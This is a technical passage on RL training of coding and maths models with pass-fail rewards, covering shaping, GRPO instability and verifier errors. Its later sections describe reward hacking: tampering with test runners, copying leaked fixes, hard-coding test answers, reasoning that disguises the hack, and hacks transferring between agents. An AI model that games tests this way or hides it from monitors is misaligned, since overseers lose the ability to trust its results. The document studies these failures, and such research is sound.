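### What keeping passes above failures doesn't protect

SWE-RM, HERO and BSR all ensure that a pass earns more than a failure on the same issue. The finer reward can still lead the policy away from passing, because training maximises the average reward over many rollouts, and a strategy that passes less often can have a higher average.

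Suppose a policy alternates between two strategies for working on an issue, and a pass earns 1. The bold strategy passes 50% of the time, and its failures look careless and earn −0.15. The careful strategy passes 40% of the time, and its failures look sensible and earn 0.15. The bold strategy averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425 and the careful one averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49, so training would shift the policy towards the careful strategy even though it solves fewer issues. With these bonuses, a strategy whose failures look sensible could still beat the bold one while passing only 33% of the time.

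A policy that could always pass an issue would gain nothing from high-scoring failures, so ranking every pass above every failure protects the best outcome on that issue. The risk remains for policies that can't always pass, which includes every policy on its hardest issues. Smaller bonuses reduce the possible loss but don't remove it.

A stronger guarantee has existed since 1999. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the environment. Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to the next state s′:

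F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ determines how much later rewards count, and γ = 1 means they count in full. In that case, when the extra rewards are summed over a complete rollout, every intermediate potential cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the last state's potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for every rollout of the issue. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's return by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank.

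Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a designer doesn't know the environment in advance, no other form of extra reward that depends on the state and action can guarantee the same result. They cite a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles near the start because it earned a reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted as much reward for riding away as it added for riding back.

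Bonuses for complete rollouts don't have this form. BSR can give two failed attempts at the same issue different totals, which the theorem doesn't allow. The guarantee also limits what potential-based shaping can do. It adds the same total to every rollout of an issue, so it can't make the totals of eight failures differ, and GRPO would subtract the added amount along with the mean. Potential-based shaping can only help a method that gives different credit to different steps.

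### Rewards for single steps

The most natural potential is the agent's chance of passing from its current state. Suppose an agent starts on the `kernS` issue with a 25% chance. Finding the right file raises it to 40%, and reproducing the crash raises it to 60%. A bad edit then lowers it to 10%, and submitting the failing patch lowers it to 0. The four changes are 0.15, 0.20, −0.50 and −0.10. They add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance. If each step gets its own change as its advantage, training encourages the search and the reproduction and discourages the edit most. A single advantage for the whole rollout would discourage all four steps equally.

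The difficulty is estimating these chances. *Math-Shepherd*, a 2024 paper by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, does this without people marking the steps. A model completes a mathematical solution several times from the end of each step. The step's label is the share of completions that reach the right answer or, in a simpler version, 1 if any of them does. A reward model learns to predict these labels and then gives the policy a reward after each step.

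Training Mistral-7B with these step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training it with a reward model that scored only complete solutions gave 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each benchmark.

*Math-Shepherd* rewards each step by the estimated chance of success rather than the change in that chance, so a policy can earn more by adding unnecessary steps. If every safe step earns 0.9, ten unnecessary steps add 9 to the total. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this behaviour with some learned reward models. Their policies repeated correct but pointless steps, and training could end with worse results than a plain reward for success produced. One of their remedies is to reward the difference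 between the scores of neighbouring steps. A repeated step doesn't change the estimated chance, so it earns nothing, as in potential-based shaping.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) describes CodePRM, a reward model that learns from execution traces (records of what code does when it runs) to score intermediate steps of reasoning. The paper argues that learned reward models in general add computation and can disagree with correctness, and it instead looks for ways to turn partial success on tests into a reliable reward.

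Labeling steps takes much more computation for software agents than for mathematics. Sampling eight completions from each step of a 40-step rollout would require 320 more agent runs, each starting from a restored copy of the project and ending with a run of the test suite.

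## Why training on pass-fail rewards becomes unstable

A training run is unstable if the policy gets worse, often suddenly, while the settings stay the same. The clearest sign is a fall in the training reward or in the score on held-out problems. Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which measures the size of the raw update and can jump sharply. Entropy may drop towards zero, so that the policy keeps repeating a few responses. Responses may also grow until they hit the length limit and fail because they are unfinished.

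These signs don't always appear together. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two failed GRPO runs that trained a 1.7B model on mathematics problems. In one, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. The gradient norm jumped only after the first decline, and estimates of how far each update moved the policy looked normal for the first 700 steps. In the other run, the reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable jump in the loss.

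If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the training reward can rise while the policy gets worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, therefore recommends tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward. It also advises against using entropy as a sign that training is going well.

### The weight of a lone pass

If one of eight rollouts passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. GRPO gives the pass an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65 and each failure −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38, so the pass's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of all seven failures combined. If the tests accepted that patch by mistake, the largest advantage in the group goes to a wrong patch.

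More generally, if a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives, this gives

A(pass) = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

A(fail) = −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

| Passes out of eight | GRPO: pass | GRPO: failure | Leave-one-out: pass | Leave-one-out: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
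| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.14 | −1.00 |

Under leave-one-out too, a lone pass has an advantage equal in size to those of the seven failures combined. The methods differ in how much weight they give that group relative to other groups. Compared with a pass in an evenly split group, a lone pass gets 2.65 times the advantage under GRPO and 1.75 times under leave-one-out. The difference grows with group size. A lone pass in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.94 under GRPO and still only 1.00 under leave-one-out.

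False passes harm training most on hard issues. If the policy solves an issue 1% of the time and the tests accept 2% of wrong patches, about two-thirds of the accepted patches are wrong. Most of these wrong patches are the only pass in their group.

Small groups add noise even when the verifier is perfect. On an issue with a true pass rate of 12.5%, a group of eight contains no pass 34% of the time, one pass 39% of the time and two passes 20% of the time. The same good patch can therefore get 2.65 or 1.73, depending on luck. Kim and colleagues argue that this noise carries over into the advantages and makes updates unstable. (Their version of the standard deviation divides by N − 1, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47.)

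*Physics-R1* (2026) treats the large advantage as a benefit. A finer reward adds variance to the denominator, which shrinks the advantage of a correct answer. The paper recommends the binary reward partly for this reason and partly because its finer reward gave credit for mathematical formatting that a policy could produce without solving the physics problem.

### What GRPO maximises

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with binary rewards, several popular algorithms maximise nearly the same thing. Each one maximises the average over tasks of h(p), where p is the pass rate on a task and h is an increasing function. The plain policy gradient has h(p) = p. Sampling a group of answers and imitating only those that pass gives something close to log p. GRPO comes close to

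h(p) = 2 arcsin √p, with slope 1/√(p(1 − p))

The slope tells how strongly the algorithm pushes on a task's pass rate. It is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, which suggests a heavy tilt towards hard tasks. But that result assumes that the trainer knows each pass rate exactly. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's general formula gives a much flatter curve:

| Pass rate | Leave-one-out | GRPO, exact pass rate | GRPO, groups of eight |
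|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With eight rollouts, the slope can't exceed 2.65, which is the advantage of a lone pass. So on average, GRPO's division favours very hard or very easy tasks over balanced ones by a factor of at most about 1.4. The larger danger is that one lucky or mistaken pass can dominate a single update.

Davis and Recht also point out that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same optimum whichever h it maximises, which is to always pass. The choice of h can affect the path of training, but they see no reason to prefer any other function to the pass rate.

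Mroueh follows the pass rate from round to round when training includes a KL penalty of strength β. If each round finds the best policy for its current weights, the next pass rate is

p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε))))

where p₀ is the starting model's pass rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, the pass rate settles at a value above p₀. It may not get there smoothly. With p₀ = 10%, β = 1 and a negligible ε, the formula gives 76%, then 53%, then 45%, where it stays. The first round overshoots because GRPO weights the rewards more heavily at a pass rate of 10% than near 50%. Real training takes many small steps, so it should overshoot less. The proof holds for any binary reward, and Gupta and Joshi draw the uncomfortable conclusion that GRPO also amplifies wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

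### Shrinking batches and slow starts

Dropping uniform groups changes both the size of a batch and the mix of tasks in it. If a batch has 64 issues with eight rollouts each, and the policy passes half the issues 1% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, about 34 groups survive, and 7% of them come from the hard issues. If the policy improves from 50% to 95% on the easier half, about 13 groups survive, and 19% come from the hard issues. A trainer that averages over the surviving groups now gives each one about 2.6 times as much influence, including any group with a false pass. Dynamic sampling keeps the batch full, but the mix of tasks still shifts.

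In *Know What You Know*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that this filter removes the hardest problems. They keep the all-fail groups and give every failure an advantage of −1, shrunk toward zero for answers the policy gave with less confidence. Because the penalty varies between answers, it doesn't cancel out on average and moves the policy away from its most confident mistakes.

A policy that almost always fails may hardly train at all. If its pass rate is 0.1% on every task, a batch of 512 rollouts contains no passes about 60% of the time, and most of the other batches contain only one. The reward curve can stay flat for a long time, and it is impossible to tell from the curve alone whether training is slow or broken.

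Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, use written feedback when every rollout fails. A person or a model describes the main mistake and suggests a fix, and the policy tries again with that advice. The trainer updates the policy only if a new attempt passes. If all the new attempts pass, it contrasts them with the earlier failures. After training on 4,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, though the retries require extra rollouts.

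### A collapse that more samples did not fix

Kazakov and Javat studied a cold start, in which a base model starts reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. They trained Qwen3-8B for one pass over 5,399 hard mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Most runs used LoRA, which adds a matrix BA to each chosen weight matrix. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how complex the change can be.

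| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

If noise from the sparse reward caused the failure, averaging over more rollouts should have helped. Kazakov and Javat tried larger batches. They also tried two kinds of update with more structure: DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of weights separately, and QuanTA, which builds its update from a chain of small tensors.

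| Method | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

Every run saw the data only once, so larger batches meant fewer updates, as few as 168 instead of 674. That accounts for some of the decline. But with the same 337 updates, rank 8 reached 64.0% and rank 64 only 8.7%, and a second random seed gave nearly the same result for rank 64. Raising the group size from 4 to 16 improved rank 256 only from 2.3% to 6.6%. Low-rank LoRA, DoRA and QuanTA all learned from the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the failure.

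"Collapse" also describes some of these runs only loosely. With batches of 256, the higher-rank LoRA runs stayed near the floor throughout, so they never began to learn. Kazakov and Javat saw a true collapse when they trained QuanTA on the MATH dataset with a constant learning rate. The reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it later prevented this.

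They attribute that collapse to the combination of sparse rewards, a batch of 64 and a learning rate that never fell, but they did not vary the reward to check. Their reward also included up to 0.75 for correct formatting, so it wasn't purely pass-fail. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so an inflated advantage for the only pass in a group can't have caused these failures. They cite work by Schulman that found no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model but different training settings.

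### Injecting errors into the verifier

Researchers can measure the effect of verifier errors by adding them on purpose. Let a be the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. If errors strike at random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With leave-one-out advantages, grading errors multiply the expected update by J, which is one minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. If those rates are 10% and 20%, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its size. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

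*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests this prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy still learned when J was positive, but more slowly or to a lower final score. It learned nothing when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. At J = 0.3, its final score was 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% when trained with an error-free verifier.

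A trainer who knows the error rates can undo their average effect by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/J, where a is the share of wrong answers that pass and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of correct ones fail, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be without errors. The trainer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that this correction and a simpler one brought the rate of success within eight attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, close to the level reached with clean rewards.

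The distribution of reward errors across groups matters as well as their rate. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the difference. Flipping every reward in an all-fail group makes it all-pass, which still gives no update. Flipping 10% of individual rewards gives an all-fail group of eight a 57% chance of at least one false pass, and a false pass that is the only one in its group gets an advantage of 2.65.

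The base model can matter more than either. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Random errors also do less harm than errors a policy can learn to cause. In arithmetic tasks where the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's real success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Wrong reference answers do an intermediate amount of harm. When researchers replaced correct references with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

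### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though a reward assigned by coin toss has J = 0 and should give the model no information about correctness. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

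Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, may reinforce habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, whatever the reward is. The second is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. The third is the model's general strength. Some researchers support this explanation because they found gains in non-Qwen models and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter.

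Because of this dispute, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward works. The dispute also limits how far the noise experiments generalise, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers usually run one program to generate rollouts quickly and another, with the same weights, to compute the updates. The programs do their arithmetic in different orders, so rounding gives them different probabilities for the same token. Most differences are tiny, but for a few tokens in a batch the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7. The second program computes the update as if its own version of the policy had generated the tokens, so these differences bias the update.

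*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates this cause by comparing the standard sampler vLLM with VeXact, which the researchers built so that its probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The model, problems and reward stayed the same. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a plain policy gradient, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

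The two failed GRPO runs with the 1.7B model also used vLLM. The matching VeXact run held its reward at around 0.93, and the pattern recurred with two other random seeds. The researchers also checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the direction set by the advantages. During the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. Without an exact sampler, reweighting tokens by the capped ratio of the two probabilities and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch came close to the VeXact result.

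Stale rollouts create another gap between sampling and training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts continuously, so a group that starts under the policy at step N may finish at step N + k, after several updates. Sharing one set of weights between sampling and training removes the copying delay, but old rollouts remain stale. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this lag from rounding differences and cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that collapse from staleness alone scales with staleness multiplied by the learning rate. The two problems also have different fixes. In another experiment the paper cites, PPO trained successfully on stale rollouts but failed when the sampler used low-precision weights.

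The learning rate may influence the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper proposes halving the learning rate at intervals. *On the Origin and Evolution* instead finds that the part caused by rounding stays roughly constant while the policy lag grows. Either way, lowering the learning rate can stabilize a run without any change to the reward.

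### How much to blame on the binary reward

In the VeXact experiments, removing a software fault was enough to keep training stable, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the reward for sudden collapse. The experiments never vary the reward, so they don't measure how much it contributes. A sparse reward could still make a policy less able to withstand mismatch or a high learning rate.

Finer rewards don't guarantee stability. The run that collapsed under Shum and colleagues' judge B used a continuous score. Xu and colleagues' unstable run with single patches differed from their stable one in more than the reward, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the reward's effect. A fair test would compare a binary and a finer reward using an exact sampler, fresh rollouts, several seeds and a learning rate tuned for each reward.

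Until someone runs that test, the binary reward is best treated as the main cause of slow starts, wasted groups and erratic updates from lone passes, but only a minor cause of abrupt collapse. There is better evidence that collapse comes from software mismatch, stale rollouts, the learning rate and errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

The balance could differ for software agents, whose longer rollouts have more time to go stale. The experiments on mismatch and injected errors used mathematics and short programs, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how verifier errors affect agent training.

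## How models exploit pass-fail tests

A policy learns to exploit faulty tests the same way it learns to fix bugs. The tests accept some wrong patches, and sooner or later the policy writes one, by accident or by using a trick it has already learned. That patch gets the same reward of 1 as a real fix and has a positive advantage. The update makes every token in the rollout more likely, including the reasoning that led to the trick, so the trick appears more often in later rollouts.

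Suppose that on one issue the policy writes a real fix 2% of the time and a wrong patch that passes the tests 6% of the time. In the softmax model, where the more common of two accepted answers gains more, training follows this path:

| Pass rate on the tests | Real fix | Wrong patch that passes | Patches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| 50% | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 86% | 10% |
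| 99% | 1.5% | 97.5% | 1% |

The share of real fixes triples at first, so a developer who checked it at a pass rate of 50% would conclude that training was working. After that, the wrong patch displaces the real fix.

One trick can also work on many issues, while a fix usually works on only one. If the policy uses a trick in 1% of its rollouts on each of 64 issues, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about five examples, and all of them push the shared parameters the same way. A fix that appears in 1% of rollouts on a single issue has only an 8% chance of appearing among that issue's eight rollouts. The reward also doesn't discourage trying to cheat, because a failed trick earns 0, the same as a failed honest attempt. It therefore favours honest work only on issues where honest work sometimes passes.

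### Routes to an unearned pass

A policy can earn a pass it doesn't deserve in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Route | What the policy does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tests | Writes code that works only for the tested cases | Tests that cover more of the issue |
| Leaked solutions | Finds the developers' fix or the hidden tests in its environment | Removing them before training |
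| Tampering | Interferes with the program that runs the tests or reports the result | Running the check out of the policy's reach |
| Guessing | Submits an answer it has little reason to trust | Rewarding honest uncertainty |

A patch copied from a leaked solution is usually correct, so better tests won't reject it. The policy has learned to search for existing solutions, which is useless on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A developer has to read the rollout as well as the patch to detect this.

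### How often tests accept wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, defines an exploit as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the developers' fix, and calls a task hackable if its tests accept one. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests for the reported bug and the first 30 lines of the fix, and told it to write patches that pass without solving the issue. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks, or 28.6%.

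Rajan then compared every passing patch with the fix, using a text comparison to remove copies and scripts to run both versions of the code on 6 to 12 inputs per task. On three of the 14 tasks, every supposed exploit was the fix itself, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Without this check, an audit counts some successful repairs as cheating.

The rate also depends on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, 57.8% of the tasks were hackable on average over three runs, and 32.0% were hackable when it saw none of the fix. The second condition is closer to training, where the policy doesn't see the fix either. The 32.0% includes harmless differences, since two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs the issue doesn't mention. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rate to 10.2%. The tasks all come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories,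 so these rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

An attack shows what the tests permit, but models may usually submit something very different. Rajan therefore also examined ordinary agent rollouts from SWE-smith, a public collection that developers used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept only rollouts whose patches passed the tests. Rajan excluded patches whose text matched the reference fixes and ran 873 of the others alongside those fixes.

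| Result for the passing patch | Number | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the fix on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Also judged wrong by a reviewing model | 60 | 6.9% |

The 19.4% is an upper limit on wrong fixes among the differences the scripts found. The reviewing model classified 91 of those 169 patches as harmless, often because they only changed the order or format of the output, and 18 as uncertain. The wrong ones included one that made an exception for the exact value in the test and another that removed security checks from a login service. A second model's review put the share of wrong patches at up to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases. The same method gave 5.4% for rollouts from R2E-Gym, another training collection, and at least 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

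The audit measures which wrong patches the tests accept. It doesn't measure what a policy learns from those patches, because the SWE-smith rollouts served as examples for a model to imitate. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training and cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP, in which leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Wrong patches that have nothing in common may do little harm, because rewarding them doesn't repeatedly reinforce the same trick.

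Adding tests can block exploits, but models often write tests that reject correct code. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would reject known exploits and ran each test on the developers' fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the fix. Some used a wrong import path, and one required a function to do the opposite of its documented behavior. Adding such a test to a reward would make every correct patch fail, so an issue that had a few false passes would then have no passes at all.

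Running the tests was more reliable than asking a model to judge them. A model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan kept only tests that, when run, accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong patch. This produced a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong patches then known in the SWE-smith data.

Tests may reject good patches more often than they accept bad ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A closer review by software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a review by experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass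 were the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the review by agents and a researcher, and 9.4% according to the engineers. More common faults included tests that required details the task never mentioned.

Those two percentages probably understate the share of exploitable tasks, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, 23 were hackable, though for some attacks the model could read the tests.

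### Cheating during evaluation

A model can score well without solving the tasks if a benchmark's environment contains the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories. According to a blog account of *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), removing the later history, hiding answer files and blocking network access lowered GLM-5.2's score from 78.8% to 57.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score barely changed, from 50.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 28.8 to 8.2 percentage points.

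Some models search for leaked answers even when there are none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried every task three times in a read-only environment with no network access and no trace of the later fix. Gui counted attempts to obtain the answer at three levels, from mildest to most severe: searching the project's history for later changes, trying to recover deleted material from its storage, and searching the rest of the machine.

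On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models in the main comparison made an attempt. Gui gives results by task and no overall rate, but a rate can be calculated from the tables for the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Excluding a build-system repair, where inspecting installed software is ordinary work, 35 of the 72 combinations of model and task included an attempt in at least one run. Kimi K2.7 Code made none on those nine tasks, and each of the two MiniMax models made attempts on eight. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, made none on any of the 20 tasks apart from ordinary inspection in the build-system repair.

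Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answers. That would explain why models try to cheat even where cheating can't succeed, but Gui did not train any models or compare versions trained with and without leaks. The models could also have learned the behaviour from other training data that shows programmers searching project histories. Gui also reports that models try to cheat more often on harder tasks, but measures difficulty by how much a model's rewards vary when it repeats a task. A model that always fails a task gets the same reward every time, so this measure picks out tasks at the edge of a model's ability rather than those beyond it.

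Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

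| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left several of the longest tasks with no data. METR also says that the wording of the prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

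These results all come from finished models under evaluation. They show that the behaviour exists but not which part of training produced it.

### Exploits learned during training

To get direct evidence, researchers have to train a policy on a faulty check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps each on 1,461 hard contest problems. The reward combined a pass-fail result with a minor component for the format of the model's reasoning. The check was faulty because a submission could interfere with the program that ran the tests and make it report a pass.

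Hu and colleagues used a second, stricter evaluator only for auditing. It ran each solution separately and compared its outputs with the expected ones. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known form of tampering, passed the faulty evaluator and failed the strict one. Requiring all three excludes suspicious code that had no effect, and code without tampering that failed the strict evaluator for another reason.

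In one setup, the prompt described the possible forms of tampering. The pass rate on the faulty evaluator rose in all four models, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to hack delayed hacking and made it less common but didn't prevent it. In another setup, the models first read synthetic documents about the testing software, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. Hacking again emerged in all four models. Both setups supplied the relevant knowledge in advance, so neither shows how often a model would discover such tricks unaided.

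The strict evaluator was also incomplete. Most of the Qwen models' passes on it came from programs that hard-coded the answers to the test cases. Moving the check to where the policy couldn't alter it had stopped the tampering but hadn't strengthened the tests.

A judge model found that the models' written reasoning hid or disguised the hack in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. When the researchers questioned the smaller Qwen model, it still identified the techniques as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as preventing hacking.

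According to the same blog account of *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Z.ai acknowledged that its commercial model GLM-5.2 had learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added a filter and a judge to suppress this, but GLM-5.2's score still fell by 21 points when the leaks were closed.

### What a model learns besides the trick

An update that reinforces a trick also reinforces the reasoning around it, so a policy may learn something broader than how to pass one kind of test. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). According to Hu and colleagues, who followed its setup, the study showed that training on coding tasks can lead a model to hack tests using what it already knows about the test environment, and found misaligned reasoning behind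 final answers that looked safe. Rajan cites it, along with two other papers, as evidence that hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment.

If this holds widely, the harm from a false pass goes beyond one bad patch. A developer who removes the trick may leave the wider change in behaviour in place. Hu and colleagues studied whether the hack itself could transfer from one coding agent to another, but they did not test for this wider change.

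They collected submissions from two of their trained models that had passed the faulty evaluator on other problems. A second agent saw these submissions as examples when writing its own code. It imitated the examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The Qwen model's submissions mostly used a hack that resembles ordinary test configuration, while the Gemma model's mostly used a cruder one that looks out of place in a solution. The table gives the share of the second agent's submissions that were confirmed hacks when it saw ten examples.

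| Second agent | Examples from Qwen source | Examples from Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the smaller open models had hack rates near zero, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce the hack. That can't explain GPT-5.5's low rate, since it is a strong programmer. But GPT-5.5 hacked more often when it got feedback. After a failed first attempt at a problem, it produced a confirmed hack in up to about 30% of cases. Hacks also spread through written plans. Every coder tested produced some hacks when the Qwen source wrote the plans, but almost none did with an untouched planner.

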